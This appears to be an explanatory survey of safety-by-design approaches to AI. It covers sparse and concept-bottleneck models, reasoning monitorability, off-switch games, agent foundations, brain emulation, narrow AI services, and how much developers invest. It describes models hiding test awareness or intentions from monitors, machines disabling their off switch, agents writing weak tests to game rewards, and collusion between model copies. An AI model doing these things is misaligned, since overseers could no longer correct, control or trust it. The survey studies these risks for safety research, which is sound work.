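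Some researchers now doubt that ordinary networks are so tangled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of a language model with 32 billion parameters. About 90 per cent of its neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. On this view, the seemingly unrelated things a neuron responds to are mostly offshoots of one original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

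### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) tried to prevent models from learning neurons that each take part in many concepts, and concepts that are each spread over many neurons. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with almost all the connections removed. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many concepts, and the network has too few connections to spread one concept over more neurons than it needs.

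The models learned from Python code. The researchers gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do each task. To remove a neuron, they froze it at its average output. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model became much worse at the task.

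One circuit, with nine connections, closes quotation marks in Python code. A piece of text in Python can start with a single or double mark but must end with the same kind. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the point where the model has to produce the closing mark.

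Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it sits inside another list, two. A signal is on at each opening bracket, and the circuit averages this signal over all the text so far instead of keeping a proper count. It then compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (an invented figure). Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete model. Tests on short lists alone would have missed it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

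However, the work was slow, taking the researchers about a day for each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. The main components of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. This seriously limits the method's use for safety, because an inspector looking for hidden misbehaviour may have no examples to start from. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some encouragement, finding that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those of ordinary models.

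The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. If computing power grew fivefold a year, the invented rate used earlier for filtering, a developer would need roughly three to four years of growth to cover the extra training, and would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for every answer. Gao and colleagues think sparse models can be made more efficient, but expect that they will never come close to the efficiency of ordinary ones. They have also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading models have many billions.

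### Making answers pass through named concepts

A design that takes less work leaves most of the network unchanged and alters how it produces its output. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates how strongly each concept on a list is present, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. A model for loan applications might have to base its answer on estimates of "stable income" and "existing debt". A bank employee could then see which estimates counted against an applicant and correct any that were wrong.

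The model loses any useful information that the list leaves out, so it is often less accurate than an ordinary model, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The size of the gap depends on how well the list covers the task, so no single figure describes it. A language model may have to write about anything, so a strict bottleneck would need an enormous list.

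The largest published language model that uses named concepts appears to be Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Guide Labs used AI to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into about 33,700 labels, and trained a small model to mark which labels applied to each passage of the training data. To check whether the concepts meant something to people, the researchers showed annotators the words most closely associated with 100 of them. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of their ratings and judged the words incoherent in 17 per cent.

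Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, its internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. The design divides this into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ comes from the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ comes from a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the network learns itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it splits into the same three parts. For example, if "mortgage" has a score of 10, 6 points might come from named concepts such as "housing finance", 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. A developer can also strengthen or weaken a named concept while the model runs, without retraining it.

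The three parts add up exactly to each score, but they would do so even with a useless list of concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out. The share of each score that comes from the named part matters more. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and they report that larger models make more of their predictions through concepts.

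The concepts in *Steerling-8B* affect the model's decisions because they feed directly into the word scores. This addresses a worry, raised by one reader in a forum discussion, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect. A label can still mislead if the network learns to pass other information through the concept it names. To reduce this risk, Madsen and colleagues replace the model's own estimates with the correct labels during part of the training.

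A more basic limitation is that the concepts enter only at the last step. Ordinary layers do all the earlier computation, including any planning, and the design does not make those layers readable. Someone could see that a sentence is about mortgages, but not why the model recommends a particular lender. Only eight of the labels concern alignment, so a plan to mislead the user could easily fall among the unnamed concepts. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that any generated token can be traced to its training data, but the method finds passages that resemble the output and does not establish that they caused it.

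Steerling-8B needs far less computing than a sparse network, partly because it makes much less of the model readable. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computing, and found that concepts carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. An ordinary model trained with as little computing as Steerling-8B would presumably do worse than those models, so Steerling-8B's lag at equal computing is probably under 10 per cent. This estimate is rough because the models differed in their data and training methods. Steerling-8B is also much smaller than the leading models, and nobody has published a test of the design at their scale.

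### Reasoning in words or in numbers

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to read without any change to the network. These models reduce their internal state to one token at a time and continue from what they have written. Developers could instead build models that pass their internal state directly to the next step, and so reason in numbers that nobody can read.

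Hidden reasoning appeals to developers because it can carry much more information than written reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits. A network would not use all of this capacity, but a developer who requires written reasoning so that people can check it may still give up some speed or ability.

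The record is useful only as far as it reflects what drives the answer, and it sometimes leaves out important things. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates internal activity into text to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the tool detected such recognition more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned it. The tool also detected it about 4 per cent of the time in ordinary use, so a figure just above 5 per cent would mean little by itself. The rate also changed as predicted when the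 researchers made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence.

Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can accidentally make monitoring harder still, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to act on them without writing them down.

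### From a complete account to a translation

In a post on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was changing its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together, but this has proved difficult. It now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and finding out why it happened. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Smith and colleagues.

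Translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to examine. One copy receives an internal state $h$ and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and produces a guess, $\hat{h}$, at the original numbers. In simplified form, training adjusts both copies to reduce

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2,$$

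the distance between the guess and the real state. A description that omits something important leads to a worse guess, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped the researchers trace unexpected answers in Russian to malformed training data.

However, this training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or clear to people. A false detail may remain if it barely worsens the guess, and the two copies could in principle develop a code that people cannot understand. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors on its live models on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

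One can read the change as support for readable designs. Two well-resourced teams have moved away from trying to explain ordinary networks completely, so anyone who needs a complete explanation may have to build a network that allows one. Some safety claims seem to need that. A translation that reveals a hidden aim is very useful, but if it reveals nothing, there could still be a hidden aim that it missed, just as tests can miss one. Mathematical proofs about a network would also be easier if its parts were few and simple.

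It could also mean that readable designs are becoming unnecessary. Translation works on the models that companies already sell, so a developer with a good translator has little reason to pay a hundred times more for a sparse model. If Cammarata is right, ordinary neurons are already clear enough to study directly, and special designs solve a problem that hardly exists. But knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how billions of connections combine to produce a decision. The difference in cost makes translation the better choice for current models. Translation still does not provide the assurance that a complete account would, and no readable design yet does so for a capable model.

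As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose using a sparse model to help explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" at every layer that convert each model's internal activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and both experiments used networks of only four layers. For a leading model, they suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would need much less computing than reproducing everything the model can do.

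## What other foundations for safe AI have been proposed, and what became of them?

A sparse network or a concept bottleneck helps people see what a model is doing, but neither determines what the model will try to achieve. Researchers have also proposed making machines unsure of their own goals, defining agency mathematically before building agents, copying the human brain, and replacing general agents with many narrow tools. No leading developer is publicly known to build its main models in any of these ways.

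### Assistance games and the off switch

An AI agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an assistance game, the machine's goal is to do what a particular person wants, but it is uncertain what that is and has to learn from the person's behaviour. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine has misjudged something.

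Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the person judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth

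$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The benefit depends on the person's decision carrying information about the action, so the machine would gain nothing by leaving the switch connected if lightning tripped it at random.

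People also make mistakes. If the person in the example errs 40 per cent of the time, they allow a good action with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 2,$$

which is no better than acting at once. More generally, let $p$ be the machine's estimate of the probability that the action is good, and $e$ the person's error rate. Waiting is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$, so waiting is better than acting only if

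$$e < 1 - p.$$

The machine should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 99 per cent sure it is right would bypass anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the machine becomes more confident about what people want. Sometimes this is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a machine that is confident and wrong would also bypass people.

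Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In the 2016 model, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty does more harm when there are more actions to choose from. Later work removed some of the model's simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is not fully rational.

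*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what the person has observed. The second condition is demanding, because one good reason to have an off switch is that a person may notice something the machine has missed.

### When the machine starts with the wrong beliefs

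*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raised a more serious objection to this kind of game, known technically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The objection applies even if the person knows exactly what they want. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One machine in ten has a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus, and calculates the −50 as +54.

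The faulty machine can still learn what the person wants, but it takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, both of which are more than 1. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and the action is disastrous, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. No strategy the person uses can make up for this loss. An off switch doesn't help either, because the faulty machine calculates that ignoring it will score higher.

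Carey then tried some repairs. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Engineers could also compensate the machine for shutting down by giving it the reward it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the switch would leave the machine slightly worse off, but fails if avoidance brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

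A wrong prior, or initial belief, can cause the same problem as a wrong sign. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when everything else has failed, so the switch should not depend on the designers having given the machine correct beliefs. He would rather rely on one small component that engineers can verify, which is close to the reasoning behind guaranteed safe AI.

Assistance games have since become more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduced an algorithm that solves much larger games than before, on a benchmark with exponentially more possible goals. Both in simulation and with real people, the resulting assistants did better than those trained in other ways, including a method modelled on pretraining followed by training on examples. They also adapted when people corrected them. The result makes assistance games a more credible rival to training on human ratings. Carey's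 objection still applies, because an assistant can be helpful in the situations its designers foresaw and still have wrong beliefs about situations they did not foresee.

### Defining agency before building agents

Carey judged his machines against four conditions Nate Soares and colleagues had set out in 2015. A machine that accepts correction should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent this, have no incentive to press the button itself, and build other machines only if they also obey. Every simple repair Carey tried violated at least one condition. For example, a large reward for obeying a shutdown order led even machines with no fault to shut down, so they did nothing useful.

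Agent foundations researchers try to define exactly concepts such as agency, intelligence and optimisation, which most AI research uses loosely. Delaney and colleagues explain that proponents of this work hope to design AI on clearer principles than deep learning allows. Developers could then have grounds to trust a system in new, high-stakes situations where they can't learn by trial and error. Some researchers, for instance, look for agents that respect particular constraints instead of pursuing a goal as efficiently as possible.

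The main centre for this research was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, shifted to more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020, and then made policy and public communication its priority. Delaney and colleagues report MIRI's explanation that it had become increasingly pessimistic that agent foundations would produce significant results in time. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski described losing his job there and applying for grants to continue. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that some alignment research continued, but much less than before.

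MIRI's reason was a lack of time, and nobody has shown that good definitions are impossible. But even with a perfect definition of a machine that accepts correction, developers would still need a way to train a neural network to fit it and a way to check that it does, and more time might not produce either. Agent foundations would be most useful to people who design an agent's reasoning directly, and leading developers do not build AI that way. AI systems that prove theorems could speed up some of the mathematics, but most of the difficulty is in choosing what to define.

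Agent foundations research also struggled to find a new institution to replace MIRI. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wrote that it still had none. A network called AFFINE had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but raised relatively little, and researchers were mostly applying individually. Some of the field's ambitions continue elsewhere. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical definition of a predictor with no stake in its answers, an attempt to define the absence of goals precisely enough to prove things about it.

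### Copying the human brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a human brain, which already has human values, so researchers would not have to define them. They would scan a brain, work out how its parts behave and run the resulting model on a computer. Delaney and colleagues note that such a system would think more like a person by definition, which might make it more likely to have acceptable values, intentions and ways of reasoning.

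This argument requires copying how the brain works, not just how the person behaves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the process that stored it. Similarly, a model that had only learned to imitate a kind person might not be kind in situations its training data never covered.

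A faithful copy of a person could still be dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person, though mostly aligned in a sense, could think very fast and modify their own mind, which would make them extremely powerful and cut them off from the rest of humanity. An almost faithful copy might be worse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that small errors in the rules for how brain connections change would probably have effects like those of long-term drug use, which leave the person recognisable but change their emotions, learning and personality.

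Delaney and colleagues also urge great caution because emulations might be conscious. Developers normally improve software by running faulty versions, resetting them and deleting them. If the software is a conscious copy of a person, each of these steps might harm someone, and researchers would probably have to run many bad copies before they made a good one. Switching off an emulation would also raise moral questions that don't arise with an ordinary program. Emulations would therefore be harder to test and control because of the same likeness to people that makes them seem safer.

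### How far brain emulation has come

Human brain emulation is still a distant prospect. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest map of a whole brain's wiring so far, that of a male fruit fly. The map covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with help from AI. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain scanned in enough detail to see individual connections, mapped by researchers at Google, is roughly one-millionth of the whole.

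Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, of a tiny worm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, at which point a human brain would still cost about $86 billion.

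A map of the wiring is not enough to emulate a brain, however. Researchers have had a map of the worm's 302 neurons for four decades, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. A researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of activity across the whole brain as the animal behaves. Even for an animal as small as a zebrafish larva, the best recordings cover only about 80 per cent of the brain and are usually too slow to catch individual signals. Most existing models also keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories.

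In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). A video showed the fly walking, grooming and feeding. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains why this was not an emulation. The programmers of the virtual body had already written the walking and grooming routines, and the brain model only switched them on and off. Even random signals could have produced lifelike movement in such a body. The glowing neural activity in the video came from a second model, of a generic fly's visual system. Carboncopies, which itself promotes brain emulation, argues that a real test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly.

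One larger project is Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain, a model trained on data that scientists would collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. If the model learns to predict brain activity without reproducing what causes it, Zanichelli and colleagues would class it as a simulation rather than an emulation.

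The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. The 2026 forum post predicts that AI as capable as people will arrive first. It estimates that an emulation would take about another year or more even with that AI's help, because preparing and scanning brain tissue takes time. A single emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced graphics processors. Emulation is therefore very unlikely to be ready in time to replace the AI that companies are building now. Brain research could also do harm by giving AI developers useful ideas before anyone can emulate a person, but the post estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

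### Many narrow tools instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI has to resemble a mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services that each perform a task, such as translation. Developing new AI is also a set of tasks, so AI services could help produce further services. Eventually the collection could do anything a general agent could do. Drexler called this "Comprehensive AI Services", replacing the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" with "comprehensive".

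The safety argument is that a service can be extremely capable without having any broad goal. A translation program might be better than every human translator, but its job ends when it has translated the text, and it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. People decide which services to combine and for what purpose. They can inspect what passes between them and use some services to check others.

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides from a January 2019 workshop, Drexler described the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it was a forecast as well as advice. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a 2019 blog post whose author had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions.

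One of the report's chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", which looks wrong as a forecast of what companies would build and sell. The leading developers now train general models to plan, use tools and work on long tasks with little supervision, and customers pay for them. To see why, suppose a job takes 60 steps, and a person needs two minutes to check each result and start the next tool. The job then takes two hours of that person's time, however fast the tools are. An agent that can do all 60 steps saves most of that time, and the customer doesn't have to work out the steps in advance.

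Drexler defended the model four years later in an essay also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wrote that it fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. He has a point, because companies have advanced AI through research and development, not through a single program that secretly rewrites itself. A company can also run one model as thousands of separate copies, each with a limited job.

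But the components are not narrow. The same model may translate a letter or find flaws in software, depending on its instructions. This doesn't refute Drexler by itself, since his report argues that a system with broad knowledge of the world can still perform a limited task safely. But it matters what keeps the system to that task. A program that can only translate is limited by its construction, while a general agent is kept to translation only by its training, instructions and permissions, which are just guards by Kletz's standard.

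Using one general model for everything also weakens the idea that services can check one another. Drexler's report describes collusion between AI systems as fragile and easy to disrupt. That is more plausible for systems that different teams built in different ways than for copies of one model, which share weaknesses and may recognise each other's reasoning. Delaney and colleagues warn that collusion would undermine safety plans in which one model oversees another.

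Drexler's model has held up better as advice. A hospital that wants to sort X-rays can use a program that does nothing else, and Dobbe recommends preferring simpler models in safety-critical settings by the same reasoning. Using a narrow program makes the hospital's system safer, but it does not stop anyone else from building a general agent. Drexler's report lists the danger that advanced services could make such agents easier to build. Somebody could also turn a collection of tools into an agent, much as they could with LawZero's predictor.

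## How much of this work do AI developers do?

Developers that sell general agents built on neural networks may also research other designs, but they seem to publish little on safety by design. The most direct evidence is from September 2024, when Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on safe AI development. They found 80 and classed two as safety by design.

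### What three companies published between 2022 and 2024

The study covers January 2022 to July 2024. An earlier version had only 61 papers because it wrongly excluded some.

| Category | Earlier version | Corrected version | Share of corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 17 | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% |
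| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0 | 0% |

More than half of the 19 papers added in the correction were about human feedback, and none was about safety by design. The feedback category ranges from training on people's ratings, which developers already use for their chatbots, to speculative ideas such as having two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. Anthropic had produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the earlier version.

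Delaney and colleagues used "safety by design" only for alternatives to deep learning. One of the two papers in this category, *Discovering Agents* (2022), tries to define rigorously what an agent is. The other may be a 2022 paper on agents that respect particular constraints, which they cite as an example of this kind of research. If so, both papers are on agent foundations, and the sample contains nothing from the three companies on guaranteed safe AI or brain emulation.

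### How the researchers found and sorted the papers

Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a public archive for papers with safety-related terms in their titles. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They read titles and abstracts, and more of the text in doubtful cases, to decide which papers were relevant. They then put each paper in the category that fitted it best, even if it could have gone in several.

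Searching titles is a poor way to find research on new designs, because a paper about a network architecture or about proving software correct may matter a great deal for safety without having a safety term in its title. The study counted no papers on interacting AI systems, for example, even though DeepMind has a whole team for game theory and multi-agent research and has published test scenarios for cooperation between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues explain that the study left out such papers for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title without the search terms.

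Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint in the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong about the study. He thought the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability research from the period. He listed three missing papers and two blog posts that he considered as good as the Anthropic web updates in the dataset. He also named two more papers that would qualify if the study defined interpretability as loosely as it defined human feedback.

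Delaney replied that neither search had found the missing papers, and that adding them afterwards would be ad hoc and would treat the companies inconsistently. The study counted something as a paper if the company called it one, so it included an Anthropic update that Anthropic's website called a paper. Conmy had also seen *Discovering Agents* labelled as interpretability, but that label came from a language model's first attempt at sorting, which the researchers then reviewed and changed.

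Conmy's list shows that the data are noisy, but adding all seven items would barely change the share for safety by design, which would fall from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent of the total. Interpretability would rise from 24 to 30 per cent. Missing design papers would make more difference, because the search found only two. If it missed another two, the share would be 4 out of 82, or about 5 per cent, which is still small.

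Unpublished research is harder to account for. A company may withhold results that would help competitors, foreign governments or people attacking its models. Delaney and colleagues expect this to affect robustness more than interpretability, because attackers can learn from research on defences. The count probably also misses much of the work on data filtering, since companies say little about pretraining. Definitions of agency have no obvious commercial value, so developers have less reason to hide them. However, a developer that had found a working replacement for deep learning would have strong reason to keep it secret.

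The number of papers also doesn't measure their quality, as Stein-Perlman points out. One commenter took the small total as evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. Stein-Perlman asked how the study could show that, and another commenter replied that counting papers was not a good way to settle the question. The study collected no outside papers for comparison.

### Counting data filtering and readable models

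A wider definition of safety by design would change the result, because Delaney and colleagues place some of the work it would include under other topics. They mention data filtering only in a footnote to their discussion of unlearning, and they discuss assistance games under power-seeking. They would presumably have put a new architecture that people can read under interpretability.

Rough limits can be estimated even without the list of individual papers. Adding every paper on unlearning and power-seeking to the original two gives 7 out of 80, or 9 per cent. Adding all the interpretability papers as well gives 26, or about a third. Both figures are generous, because unlearning mostly happens after a model has learned the dangerous material, and most interpretability research is about explaining networks that already exist. The share under a wider definition is probably much closer to 9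 per cent than to a third, unless the title search missed many papers on filtering or architecture.

The definition matters more for research published since the study. In 2025 Anthropic trained models on data without text about weapons, and OpenAI trained sparse networks with circuits that people can trace (the sections on training data and on readable models give the results). Neither company was replacing deep learning, so neither experiment would count under the 2024 definition. But both changed how a model is built in order to make it safer or easier to check. Whether developers do almost no safety by design therefore depends on which definition is used.

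### Research in 2025

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a broader but rougher survey. It draws on a year of alignment papers and forum posts, but the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic and are not specialists in most of them. The review groups guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and research on building human-like social instincts into AI under the heading "safety by construction". It lists 13 works for these three topics combined, from inside and outside companies, compared with 44 for sparse autoencoders and related tools alone.

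The review also lists 14 works by Google DeepMind. Judging by the titles, most concern interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, or monitoring a model's written reasoning, and none proposes formal guarantees or a replacement for deep learning.

MONA, a method for training agents, is the closest of these to a design change. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an agent for a scheme that takes several steps to work, such as writing weak tests so that its later code will pass them. MONA trains the agent to optimise one step at a time, while a supervisor who looks further ahead approves or rejects each step. This gives the agent much less to gain from setting up a later cheat. The agent is still a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so MONA is safety by design only in the wider sense.

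Research on control, which tries to get useful work safely out of an AI system that may be misaligned, grew quickly. One method is to have a weaker but more trusted model check the system's code. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three companies up to July 2024. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed 22 works on it from the whole field and named all three companies among those pursuing it. So developers can take up a neglected subject within about a year. But control adds protection around an existing model, and a developer can adopt it without changing how it trains the model.

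Evidence from 2026 on how much of this work developers do is mixed. Moonshot removed hacking material from the later training of a leading open-weight model, extending filtering from small experiments to a major release. But Anthropic's interpretability team, like Google DeepMind's before it, moved from seeking complete explanations of neural networks to developing tools that work on ordinary models.

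### Plans and teams

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies for managing severe risks. Delaney and colleagues describe these policies as setting out how a company will monitor its systems for dangers and respond with suitable protections as it scales up to more capable models. The policies cover testing and protecting the next model of the present kind, so a company could follow one fully without ever considering whether to build a different kind of system.

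Not every company has published a research plan. Arb Research found no public alignment plan from OpenAI, only the personal views of one of its researchers. Anthropic has spread its thinking over several documents, including a list of recommended research directions. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025.

The names of the companies' safety teams also indicate their priorities. Arb Research lists interpretability teams at all three. Anthropic also has teams for control, evaluations and the character of its models, and Google DeepMind has teams for human oversight, risk assessment and loss of control. No team on the list is named for mathematical guarantees, predictors without goals or alternatives to deep learning.

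Two teams come closest to this work. OpenAI has a "Pretraining Safety" team, and pretraining is the stage at which data filtering matters most. Google DeepMind has a Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies what agents have reason to do. *Discovering Agents* had six authors, four of whom were among the Google DeepMind safety researchers the review named in 2025, so the company had kept much of the relevant expertise. However, a team's name is weak evidence of what its members work on, and a large team may include one or two people working on something quite different.

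### Staff and money

The number of papers is a poor measure of effort, because a short theoretical paper takes far less work than an experiment that trains several models from scratch. Staff numbers would be a better measure, but they are scarce and imprecise. Arb Research compared five large AI companies and estimated that their safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of all staff at the highest and less than 1 per cent at the lowest. These are upper limits, and they depend on how a company organises itself. Meta, for example, describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, so there is no separate team to count.

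For particular approaches, the review estimates full-time staff across the whole field:

| Approach | Estimated full-time staff | Funders that Arb Research names |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's behaviour through training | More than 500 | Most of the industry |
| Monitors and filters around a finished model | 100 or more | Most of the big developers |
| Sparse autoencoders and related tools | 50–100 | Nearly everyone, including frontier developers |
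| Data filtering | 10–50 | Anthropic and academic groups |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | A British government agency, charities and Canadian research institutes |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | The same British agency, charities and a private donor |
| Human-like social instincts | 1–5 | One charity |

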